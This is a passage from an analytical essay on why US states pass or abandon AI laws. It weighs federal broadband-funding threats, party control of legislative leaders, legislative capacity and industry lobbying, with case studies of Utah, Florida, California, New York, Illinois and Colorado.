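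Some details are hard to reconcile. The article defines low activity as having no AI legislation, although every state had at least one bill. It also groups Virginia with states that have Republican governors for transparency bills, but with states that have Democratic governors for governance bills. Coverage measures how much activity a recipe accounts for, but the article does not describe results for consistency, which measures how reliably states that fit a recipe show the outcome.

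The data end in October 2025, before the executive order, and Denford and colleagues say the order's effect is hard to assess. Their recipes may describe which states wanted AI laws when passing one cost no federal money. That is a useful baseline, but the recipes can't show which states would give up federal money to keep such a law.

### Two studies that point the other way

Eunji Emily Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), a Georgia Tech dissertation, uses logistic regression to estimate how features of a bill and its state changed the odds of passage for more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were more likely to pass when the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, when they had more co-sponsors, and when the state had more institutional capacity or technology workers. They were less likely to pass in states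 with larger economies. Kim suggests this is because big states have more interest groups to satisfy and more demanding procedures.

Kim's results are about the odds that a single bill passes, so they don't really contradict Brookings. Suppose a large state introduces 30 AI bills and passes 6, while a small one introduces 4 and passes 2. Each bill in the large state has worse odds, 20 percent against 50, but the large state passes three times as many laws. Kim's result for institutional capacity also suggests that a well-equipped government matters more than a big economy. A state can have a large economy without having much legislative staff.

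*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of the idea that money shapes what states do about AI. The researchers read 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 state education departments and Puerto Rico and recorded which topics each document covered. They used the Mann-Whitney U test to check whether states that covered a topic differed from those that didn't. The test compares two groups by rank, so one state with extreme spending doesn't skew the result.

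They found almost no relationship between a state's capacity and what its guidance covered. States whose guidance discussed funding and budgets spent a median of $17,785 per pupil, compared with $17,102 for those whose guidance did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Broadband access did not predict whether guidance discussed equal access to AI, and the partisan makeup of the legislature did not predict any of the equity topics they tested. The one clear match was that states with more Native students were more likely to discuss tribal communities.

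The test's limits explain part of this. Only 3 of the 36 documents left out professional development, so comparing them with the rest could miss even a large difference. The coding also records whether a topic appears, not how well the document handles it. Hawaii's guidance is 2 pages long and Illinois's is 408, and both count as covering professional development. Because the sample contains only places that issued guidance, it can't show whether capacity affects the decision to issue any.

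Still, the study shows one way a state with little capacity can write policy. Wyoming copied its guidance word for word from a template by TeachAI, an education initiative that the nonprofit Code.org helped launch. Utah and West Virginia adapted the template, and 28 of the 36 documents cited TeachAI. A poor state could write a frontier AI law the same way, by copying or adapting the California, New York or Illinois statute. School guidance is nonbinding, though, and no federal grant depended on what it contained.

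### The money at stake

The grant is much larger than the cost of a regulator. Missouri has feared losing nearly $1 billion, about 2 percent of its $50.7 billion annual budget (Kellogg 2026, *Kehoe signs $50.7B Missouri state budget into law, issues over 60 vetoes*). In California the comparable sum is at most about $440 million, or about 0.13 percent of the state's budget. The $440 million is the difference between the state's total BEAD allocation of roughly $1.86 billion, according to the California Public Utilities Commission, and the $1.42 billion that NTIA approved for building networks, according to Fierce Network (2026).

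Budget totals are not quite comparable, because some states count federal money and others don't. California's figure covers only state funds, while Missouri's probably includes federal ones, so Missouri's loss would be a larger share of the money it raises itself than its budget total suggests. Population gives a fairer comparison, so the table below uses the 2020 census and the BEAD allocations that NTIA announced in 2023. For Louisiana, Illinois and New York, only part of the allocation can be at stake, so the table gives the full allocation as a ceiling.

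| State | Whole BEAD allocation | Non-deployment money at stake | At stake per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | $1.36 billion | Under $1.36 billion | Under $291 |
| Missouri | $1.74 billion | Nearly $1 billion | About $160 |
| New Mexico | $675 million | $293 million | About $138 |
| Illinois | $1.04 billion | Under $1.04 billion | Under $81 |
| New York | $665 million | Under $665 million | Under $33 |
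| California | $1.86 billion | At most $440 million | About $11 |

The three states with frontier laws have the least to lose per resident, mostly because the BEAD formula favors rural states. Even if Illinois lost its entire allocation, its loss per resident would be about half of Missouri's. Six states are too few to prove that funding affected whether states regulated, but the figures support the earlier argument that the threat is weakest for states that were already likely to regulate.

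The money is also a one-time payment. A state that loses it can't offer the new training programs or library connections it had planned, but it doesn't have to close a hospital or lay off teachers. So λ, the pain of losing a federal dollar in the opt-out rule, should be lower than it would be for Medicaid money.

### Missouri and New Mexico

In 2026 Missouri state senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, sponsored a bill on liability for harm caused by AI. It stalled over fears that Missouri would lose nearly $1 billion in federal funds, according to PYMNTS's *White House Pressures GOP-led States to Back Off AI Regulations* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Nicola said, "I'm offended that the president would threaten us."

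At the time, NTIA was not letting any state spend its non-deployment money, so Missouri's legislators gave up a bill to protect their chance of a payment the state might never have received.

Fear of losing money may not have been the only reason the bill failed, or even the main one. Most bills fail anyway, and the White House was also lobbying Missouri directly. A legislator who disliked the bill could cite broadband as a more polite reason to oppose it. Missouri had also turned down federal money before, when it took none of the 2009 unemployment offer and when its legislature refused to expand Medicaid. But those programs would have cost the state money, while keeping the broadband grant only required it not to regulate AI. Concern for the budget and loyalty to a Republican president were both reasons to oppose the bill in 2026, so one can't tell from Missouri which mattered more.

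New Mexico separates the two a little better, because Democrats control its government. *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding* (Davis, 2026) reports that Jeff Lopez, who directs the state's broadband office, told legislators in June 2026 that passing AI rules could put the $293 million at risk. That is 43 percent of the state's BEAD money, which New Mexico wants to spend partly on workforce training and connecting schools and libraries. His office had reviewed existing state laws and found none that conflicted with the executive order. It had also advised legislators on AI bills during that year's session and offered to do so again.

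A broadband agency was therefore helping to vet AI legislation in a state whose governing party opposes the president. This doesn't prove that New Mexico dropped or weakened any bill, and Lopez thought BEAD money was probably safer than other federal funds because it came from a bipartisan law. Representative Tara Lujan, a Democrat, welcomed the advice but did not think the state should have to "curtail what we need to do." The committee expected to consider AI bills before the 2027 session, so New Mexico will soon be a better test of whether the risk of losing a grant can stop a Democratic legislature that wants to regulate AI.

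### California takes the money

In autumn 2026 California had to choose between its own internet rules and a $1.42 billion federal grant for broadband deployment, which would connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, describes a clause, Condition 50, that would require any state taking the money to stop enforcing its rules on broadband prices and net neutrality against the companies receiving it. The ban on enforcement would last 14 years, cover those companies' customers throughout the state, and apply to laws the state had not yet passed.

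The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated that accepting these terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040 (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). That is eleven times the value of the grant. It is an upper estimate from a group that opposes the condition, but even a quarter of it would exceed the grant.

California accepted anyway. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the state's Public Utilities Commission called the terms vague and said they did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

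The $1.42 billion grant is about 0.4 percent of one year's state budget, and the companies will spend it over several years, so California did not need it to stay solvent. But a governor who turned it down would have had to explain the decision to 270,000 households and businesses, while weaker internet rules would add only a little to each of millions of monthly bills. Johnson notes that California was the last state to accept its BEAD money, so even New York, which has its own law requiring cheap internet plans, had already accepted.

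Under the opt-out rule, a state must give up either the law or the money. California tried to keep both and let a court decide. The risk is having to repay the grant, which is easier for a wealthy state. California could repay $1.42 billion with some political embarrassment. To repay $1 billion, Missouri would have to find 2 percent of a year's budget at short notice, so it has much more reason to obey a condition that might be illegal.

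California's wealth does not always make it defiant. *California backs down to Trump admin* reports that Assemblymember Tasha Boerner shelved a bill in July 2025 after a call with NTIA. The bill would have made internet providers offer a $15 monthly plan. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, later said in a speech that states receiving BEAD money must exempt the funded providers from price regulation, Community Networks reported. Providers had also lobbied against the bill, and Boerner had already lowered the internet speeds it required after talking to them, so the call may have been only the last of several pressures.

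A condition about AI would be easier for California to resist than Condition 50, because a court is more likely to find a broadband condition related to the purpose of the grant. The non-deployment money is also less than a third of the sum California has just accepted under protest. If NTIA attached an AI condition to that money, California would probably sign and keep enforcing SB 53, or go without the money. It seems very unlikely to repeal the law for $11 per resident.

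## Party control: which legislatures press on and which withdraw

Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier AI laws, and the Brookings researchers found that a Republican-leaning electorate was enough on its own to predict few AI bills. But some Republican legislators have supported AI regulation. In 2026 a Republican in Utah wrote a frontier bill that a House committee approved with no votes against, and Florida's Republican Senate passed an AI bill by 35 votes to 2. Neither became law, because Republican leaders in each state's House kept the bill from a final vote. The partisan gap may therefore have as much to do with pressure on a few leaders as with what Republican legislators want.

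### What legislators wanted before the White House objected

The most useful evidence of what legislators themselves want dates from before the federal government opposed state AI laws. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, but none from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all legislators.

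About two-thirds of those who answered thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed much more over how to regulate:

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefers formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
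| Prefers less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties has to be roughly 18 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The bottom four gaps are that large. The top two are smaller, but a survey of this size could easily miss a real difference of ten points. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in it.

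Jacobson and colleagues then studied four episodes of AI lawmaking between 2019 and 2022, using votes, testimony and floor debates. A 2019 Idaho bill originally required courts' risk-assessment software, which helps judges decide whom to release before trial, to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped the bias requirement but kept a requirement for public access to the software's documentation, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry had helped draft the bill because the software threatened its business.

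In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Colorado's 2021 law against discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. The state's 2022 limits on facial recognition won some Republican support, after six academics testified in favor and only two witnesses testified against.

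Jacobson and colleagues conclude that Republicans will often support transparency rules but resist stricter regulation and anything framed as racial justice. They warn that this agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to head off a stronger one. They studied only laws that passed, so they could not see bills that partisanship had killed.

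Frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, so they resemble the rules both parties accepted in this period. If legislators' views had stayed the same, a frontier bill should have had a fair chance in a Republican state.

Views may have shifted since then. Jacobson and colleagues point to 2025 research showing growing partisan divides in public opinion on AI governance. However, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the announcement of Utah's frontier bill in Utah Policy, claimed that 90 percent of the state's voters supported the bill. A sponsor's poll number deserves some skepticism, and voters who like a description of a bill may like the bill less after a president of their own party attacks it.

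### Utah's HB 286

In 2024 Utah became the first state to pass a law specifically on generative AI, requiring companies to disclose when people were talking to a machine. In January 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work in sales at Google, proposed going further with HB 286.

The Utah Legislature's bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), borrowed heavily from other states' frontier laws. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds and required a published safety plan, quarterly reports on risks from internal use, and whistleblower protection. Its incident-reporting deadline matched California's, and its maximum fines matched those in New York and Illinois. It did not require an outside audit.

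HB 286 defined reportable incidents more broadly than the three laws that passed. It included the theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The enacted laws count these only if someone is killed or injured.

It also covered harm to individual children. Large developers would have needed a separate child protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors would foreseeably use. They would also have had to report any case where the chatbot did something to a minor that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. A single teenager's suicide could therefore trigger a report, though one death falls far short of the other laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

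The Deseret News (2026) reported in January that some of Utah's top AI policy experts worried Fiefia's proposals might run afoul of the Trump administration. A House committee approved the bill anyway, with no votes against.

On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Utah Senate's majority leader. It says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and calls the bill "unfixable". The memo gives no legal argument and doesn't mention the loss of broadband money or any other penalty. But by calling the bill unfixable, the White House ruled out the usual way to save a bill, which is to amend it until the objector gives in.

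Days later, during the House floor debate, Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" HB 286, which sets a bill aside without a vote. It never came back, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said lawmakers would keep studying it and that he understood the administration's concerns. The House filed it among its failed bills on March 6, the last day of the session (BillTrack50, 2026). The bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate.

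Pressure from the White House is the most likely reason the bill failed. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, told Axios, in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." McKay wanted the bill to pass and had reason to blame an outsider, and most state AI bills fail without federal pressure. But this bill had reached the floor with unanimous committee support, and its own party's leader shelved it within days of the memo.

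On June 23 Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. McCay had thought the bill's death was a good thing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*. But the state's Senate president, Stuart Adams, and another Republican incumbent lost primaries the same night, as KSL's *Stuart Adams, Trevor Lee, Dan McCay lose reelection bids in Utah Legislature* reported, so many voters may have wanted new people. Fiefia's win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, but not that doing so wins votes.

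Fiefia now moves to the Senate and has talked of introducing another bill in 2027, perhaps a stronger one. The House, where HB 286 stalled, would still have to pass it.

### Florida's stalled bill

In Florida, the main supporter was Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, who promoted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would, among other things, give parents a right to control their children's interactions with AI chatbots. The bill cleared a committee 18 to 0 and passed the full Senate 35 to 2 on March 4 (Florida Senate, 2026).

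House Speaker Daniel Perez would not bring Florida's AI Bill of Rights to a vote. "We do believe that the federal government should take care of AI," he said (Central Florida Public Media, *Senate approves House-obstructed 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2026). The bill died on March 13 without House action. DeSantis included the proposal in a special session at the end of April, and the Senate passed it again, 37 to 1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026), but the House ignored it a second time.

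Perez's explanation sounds like deference to the president, but there was another reason to block the bill. Under Perez the House opposed most of DeSantis's ideas, according to News From The States, and in the special session it took up none of the governor's priority bills, as The Florida Channel's *4/28/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026) noted. One of those bills, unrelated to AI, would have let parents opt out of vaccinating their children. A speaker feuding with a governor may find it convenient to say the White House should handle the matter, so Florida is weaker evidence of federal influence than Utah.

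Perez deferred to the White House even though it had also said it would not target state laws that protect children, and protecting children was a large part of what the Florida bill did.

In November 2026 the new House speaker, Republican Sam Garrison, urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent after two years of deferring to Washington, according to Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*.

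### Why one leader is enough

A few people in each state can stop a bill alone. Leaders in each chamber, such as the speaker or majority leader, decide which bills reach the floor, and the governor can veto. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls these positions choke points. He told Bloomberg Government that the people who hold them "get cowed and intimidated" while ordinary legislators push regulations they believe in (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026).

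When a bill needs the approval of several leaders, the White House can sharply lower its chances by persuading just one of them. In an invented example, four leaders decide independently, and each has a 90 percent chance of letting the bill through. The bill then has a 66 percent chance of getting past all four. If the White House persuades one leader, lowering that leader's chance of letting it through to 30 percent, the bill's overall chance falls to 22 percent.

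It also means that votes show little about how the pressure works. The full House never voted on HB 286 in Utah or on the AI Bill of Rights in Florida, so no House member in either state had to choose publicly between the bill and the president. A roll-call analysis like the one by Parinandi and colleagues would miss both cases.

A single leader can block a bill in Democratic states too, as Newsom's 2024 veto showed. But apart from the grants, Trump has little to offer a Democratic governor or threaten one with. A Republican speaker may also want Trump's endorsement, or at least want to avoid being attacked by him before a primary. Industry can give campaign money to leaders in either party.

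### Republicans who regulated anyway

Texas, which has a Republican governor and legislature, passed an AI law, HB 149, in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, the law requires state agencies to tell residents when they are dealing with AI on a government website. It also bans collecting biometric identifiers, such as face scans, without consent, and restricts the use of generative AI to make sexual material involving children.

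The law's sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, was not particularly worried that the White House would target it, calling it "well within the intent of the White House's framework." He said Texas had banned things it definitely did not want AI to do, while other states regulated "what AI could theoretically do." Frontier laws fall into the second group, because the mass-casualty disasters they aim to prevent have not yet happened.

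Texas passed its law six months before the order existed, and the law requires little of AI developers, so it does not show that a Republican state will defy the order. Texas legislators had started with a broader proposal. In January 2025, *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) described it as one of the most comprehensive in the country, with documentation duties for companies that use AI to serve the public. Indiana's governor, also a Republican, signed a measure in 2026 that was narrow like the Texas law and barred health providers from processing claims with automated systems alone.

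Illinois fits less well with the idea that Republicans oppose frontier laws on principle. SB 315 is the strictest of the three statutes, and it passed the legislature with nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Most Republican legislators must therefore have voted for it, half a year after the executive order. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," the Democratic sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said when asked about Trump's threat.

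Those Republicans could not have stopped the bill, because Democrats control both chambers. They therefore risked little by voting yes, and the White House probably had little reason to lobby them.

In early March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills. But one of them, Ohio representative Thad Claggett, who was rewriting a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood, told Axios that he would contact the White House at some point to see if it had any input.

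A larger letter followed on June 16, when 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the three-year ban on some state AI laws in the draft Great American AI Act. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to Senator Moore's office (*203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). The signers objected that the draft would override state laws on AI development without replacing their protections, and warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the ban in court. They said they were willing to work with Congress on a national policy.

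Fiefia and six other Utah legislators signed the letter. Nobody from Florida, Missouri or Texas did. The signers make up less than 3 percent of the country's state legislators, and signing a letter is much easier than passing a law against the president's wishes. The letter shows that some Republicans in most states want to keep the power to regulate AI, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

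Republican governors have also gone a little further, but they have aimed their requests at Congress. In September 2026 Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX" at the time. Both requirements were central to the bill that Utah's legislature had shelved six months earlier. By asking for a federal law, Cox could support them without challenging the administration's view that Washington should write the rules.

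### Staff, pay and session length

Legislatures differ widely in how much work they can do. California's members serve nearly full time with professional staff, while in many smaller states legislators meet for a few weeks and have other jobs. Political scientists call this difference legislative professionalism and usually measure it with the Squire Index, which compares a legislature's salaries, staff and days in session with those of Congress.

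Langehennig ranked 43 states on this index of legislative professionalism and counted the AI bills in each state's 2023–24 sessions. California, Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts were the most professional, and South Dakota, Utah, North Dakota and New Hampshire the least. Highly professional Democratic legislatures tended to introduce many AI bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho introduced one each.

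Legislative professionalism is hard to separate from party. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures and Republicans two, while Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional and Democrats one. To measure the effect of party alone, a researcher would compare Democratic and Republican legislatures with similar staff, pay and sessions. Both ends of the ranking offer little to compare, so a few unusual states can change a statistical model's estimate a lot.

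Some states don't fit the pattern. Republican Texas ranked 24th in professionalism but 7th in AI bills, and Virginia, with divided control, ranked 33rd in professionalism but 5th in AI bills. Utah is near the bottom in professionalism, yet it wrote the first generative AI law and a detailed frontier bill. Raw counts can mislead because legislatures that introduce more bills overall will also introduce more on AI. But Utah's record suggests that a small legislature can write a serious AI law if it has a motivated sponsor and statutes to copy from.

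Legislative professionalism may matter more once the pressure starts. The White House memo arrived about three weeks before the end of Utah's session, which ran from January 20 to March 6. Legislators had little time to find out what the administration disliked, check whether the threat had any legal basis and negotiate. A legislature that sits for most of the year can wait out a memo, and one with its own lawyers can get a legal opinion on it. If professionalism does matter more under pressure, Republican states are more exposed partly because their legislatures tend to be smaller operations, and some of the apparent effect of party is due to the legislative calendar.

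### Ideology, loyalty or an ally's threat

Republicans' ideological preference for lighter oversight explains what kind of AI law they write. The laws they have passed in Texas and Indiana deal with specific uses of AI. Ideology explains less well why Utah's and Florida's bills failed, since nearly every Republican who got to vote on them voted yes.

Republican legislators may also defer to a Republican president out of loyalty, even when he can do nothing to them. Perez's stated reason for blocking Florida's bill fits this explanation, as does Claggett's plan to consult the White House. But Illinois Republicans overwhelmingly voted yes, even though they knew Trump opposed state AI laws and could easily have voted no. They may be more moderate than Utah's Republicans, so their votes are only suggestive evidence against the loyalty explanation.

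The remaining explanation is that a threat weighs more when it comes from an ally, because the people receiving it have more to lose. The opt-out rule can represent this as a change in $V$, the value of the law to the lawmakers who can block it. Take two copies of state C from the earlier example that differ only in which party controls them. Each has a net gain of 100 from its AI law and an expected loss of 80 in federal money. Suppose defying Trump adds 30 to the gain for Democratic leaders, who win credit with their voters, and subtracts 30 for Republican leaders. The Democratic state passes the law because its gain of 130 exceeds the expected loss. The Republican state's gain falls to 70, so it drops the law.

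Fear of the president fits most of the evidence. It accounts for a Utah bill failing after a memo that contained no penalty, for leaders rather than members blocking bills, and for Illinois Republicans voting freely when their votes didn't matter. Within a single state, though, fear is hard to distinguish from loyalty, because a speaker who fears the president and one who admires him will shelve the same bill and give the same reason. Comparing retiring legislators with those facing a primary would help, since fear should fade once a legislator no longer needs the president's support, while loyalty should not.

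The 2027 sessions in Utah and Florida will test how much individual leaders matter, because both states will still be Republican and Trump will still be president. If Florida's House passes a chatbot bill under Garrison, Perez was a bigger obstacle than the party. If the bill stalls again even though the speaker wants to act, pressure from Washington probably affects more legislators than just the speaker.

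## Industry presence: how AI companies affect state rules

The White House has more ways to hurt a Republican speaker than a Democratic one, but AI companies can lobby, donate and sue in any state. Industry presence is the share of the AI industry's staff, investment, data centers and lobbying located in a state. It can make a legislature more or less likely to regulate AI, and in California it has done both.

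Five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Microsoft and Amazon have theirs in or near Seattle. None of the seven is based in New York, Illinois or Colorado. Data centers are more scattered because companies build them where land and power are available, and Virginia and Texas have the most. A data center brings construction work and property taxes to a state, but few of the people who design the models.

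Hosting AI developers helps California regulate them. Most of the employees who might report a dangerous model are covered by California labor law, and the state has many experts in the technology at its universities. The companies also can't easily leave because their engineers live there, and SB 53 would still apply to the companies wherever they moved.

But California could also lose tax revenue if AI companies expand elsewhere. Their staff pay state income tax on high salaries and stock gains, and a company can open its next office in Texas even if it never moves its headquarters. Before Newsom vetoed the frontier AI bill SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill might make businesses flee the state, according to Fortune (2024). Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, also urged him not to sign it.

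Where AI companies are based is a poor predictor of which states pass laws. Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, has no frontier law, while New York and Illinois passed theirs without hosting a leading developer's headquarters. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counted 1,116 state AI bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law. California ranked in the top three states for bills introduced but not in the top ten for bills passed. Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most, with 43 laws between them. These totals are crude, but they suggest that AI bills have a harder time in California than its reputation implies.

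### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required specific safeguards from AI developers, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to describe what they already do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compares the two bills in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures against critical harm before it began training a model. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

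Legislators weakened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom, dropping a proposed regulatory agency and the attorney general's power to sue developers before any harm occurred, according to *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should handle AI regulation. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also opposed it.

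After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier models. It reported in June 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on its recommendations. SB 53 was much narrower from the start, and amendments on September 5, 2025 narrowed it again:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
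|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes, from 2030 | No |
| Size test, besides computing power | Model cost over $100 million to train | Developer's revenue over $100 million | Developer's revenue over $500 million |
| Who could change the coverage | A new Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | $10 million | $1 million |

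SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first offense involving a model that used $1 billion of computation, but only if the model caused harm or posed an imminent danger. A developer can incur SB 53's smaller fine just by failing to publish a document.

Other September amendments removed protection for contractors who report dangers, including the outside testers and auditors most likely to find them. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and instead had to send the state a confidential summary. Legislators also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm.

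The committee's analysis describes these changes as a response to "opposition concerns." The UC Davis article quotes Politico's description of the bill as the product of "months of intense discussions" with the industry, including Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizmodo reported that legislators reduced the detail companies had to disclose, partly at the tech industry's request.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the amendments. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It told legislators that the bill would make companies' existing voluntary practices mandatory, and argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on their safety programs. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which already did most of what the bill required.

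Anthropic was the only frontier developer among SB 53's registered supporters. No frontier developer registered opposition under its own name, because trade groups opposed the bill on the large companies' behalf. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it outright. The state Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom about avoiding "duplication and inconsistencies" but did not mention SB 53, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.

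The three groups that wanted more amendments argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's revenue. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built influential models while still small. Newsom's working group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. The argument would also have suited the trade groups' large members, since a law without a revenue test would put the same duties on their smaller rivals. Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

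The groups also lost on enforcement. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, and they objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. The final act includes no such grace period and keeps the whistleblower rules for employees.

California's AI transparency bill passed the state Senate 37 to 0. After Governor Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step," according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

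In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security." SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and its strictest duties apply only to the richest companies, so coverage was probably not his main objection. He was probably influenced more by SB 53's lighter duties, the softer industry opposition, and the fact that Congress had just tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI.

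### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became weaker between June 2025, when the legislature passed it, and March 2026, when Hochul signed an amendment. As passed, it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, and it protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The amended version lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, drops the whistleblower protections and adopts much of California's wording, so New York's law now largely follows a text that legislators negotiated with developers in the developers' home state. Who asked for each change is less clear in New York than in California.

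Even after these concessions, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked the Commerce Department in February 2026 to put the RAISE Act on its list of disfavored laws. They said the act made New York a "de facto national regulator," according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). A state can therefore win over the companies and still face the federal penalty.

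Illinois, by contrast, added yearly audits to the shared text. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that AI safety experts thought the bill would be the country's leading check on the major AI companies. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to PulseAugur's *Illinois passes landmark AI safety law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a summary of news coverage. OpenAI also wanted other states to pass similar laws.

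That was a big change for OpenAI, which had said in 2024 that regulating AI was a job for the federal government. But the audit it accepted is fairly mild, since it holds a company only to its own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains. The audits don't start until 2028, which gives Congress time to replace the requirement.

### Colorado

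Colorado is not home to a leading developer, but it passed a much broader law than any of the three frontier states. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at school. It required developers and the organizations using their systems ("deployers") to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also needed risk-management policies and regular impact assessments of each system.

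Colorado's leaders were uneasy about the state's AI law long before Washington objected. Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" as he signed it, and weeks later he joined the attorney general, Phil Weiser, and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, in promising to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser, a US senator, two members of Congress and Denver's mayor asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027 because they worried it would drive business out of the state. That August a special session delayed it to June 30, 2026 without changing its content.

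Colorado's early retreat came before the December 2025 executive order, which singled out the state's law. Economic competition, one of the mechanisms Shipan and Volden describe, explains the retreat better than federal coercion does, even though a developer could not have escaped the law by moving away, because it applied to systems that affected Colorado residents wherever the company was based.

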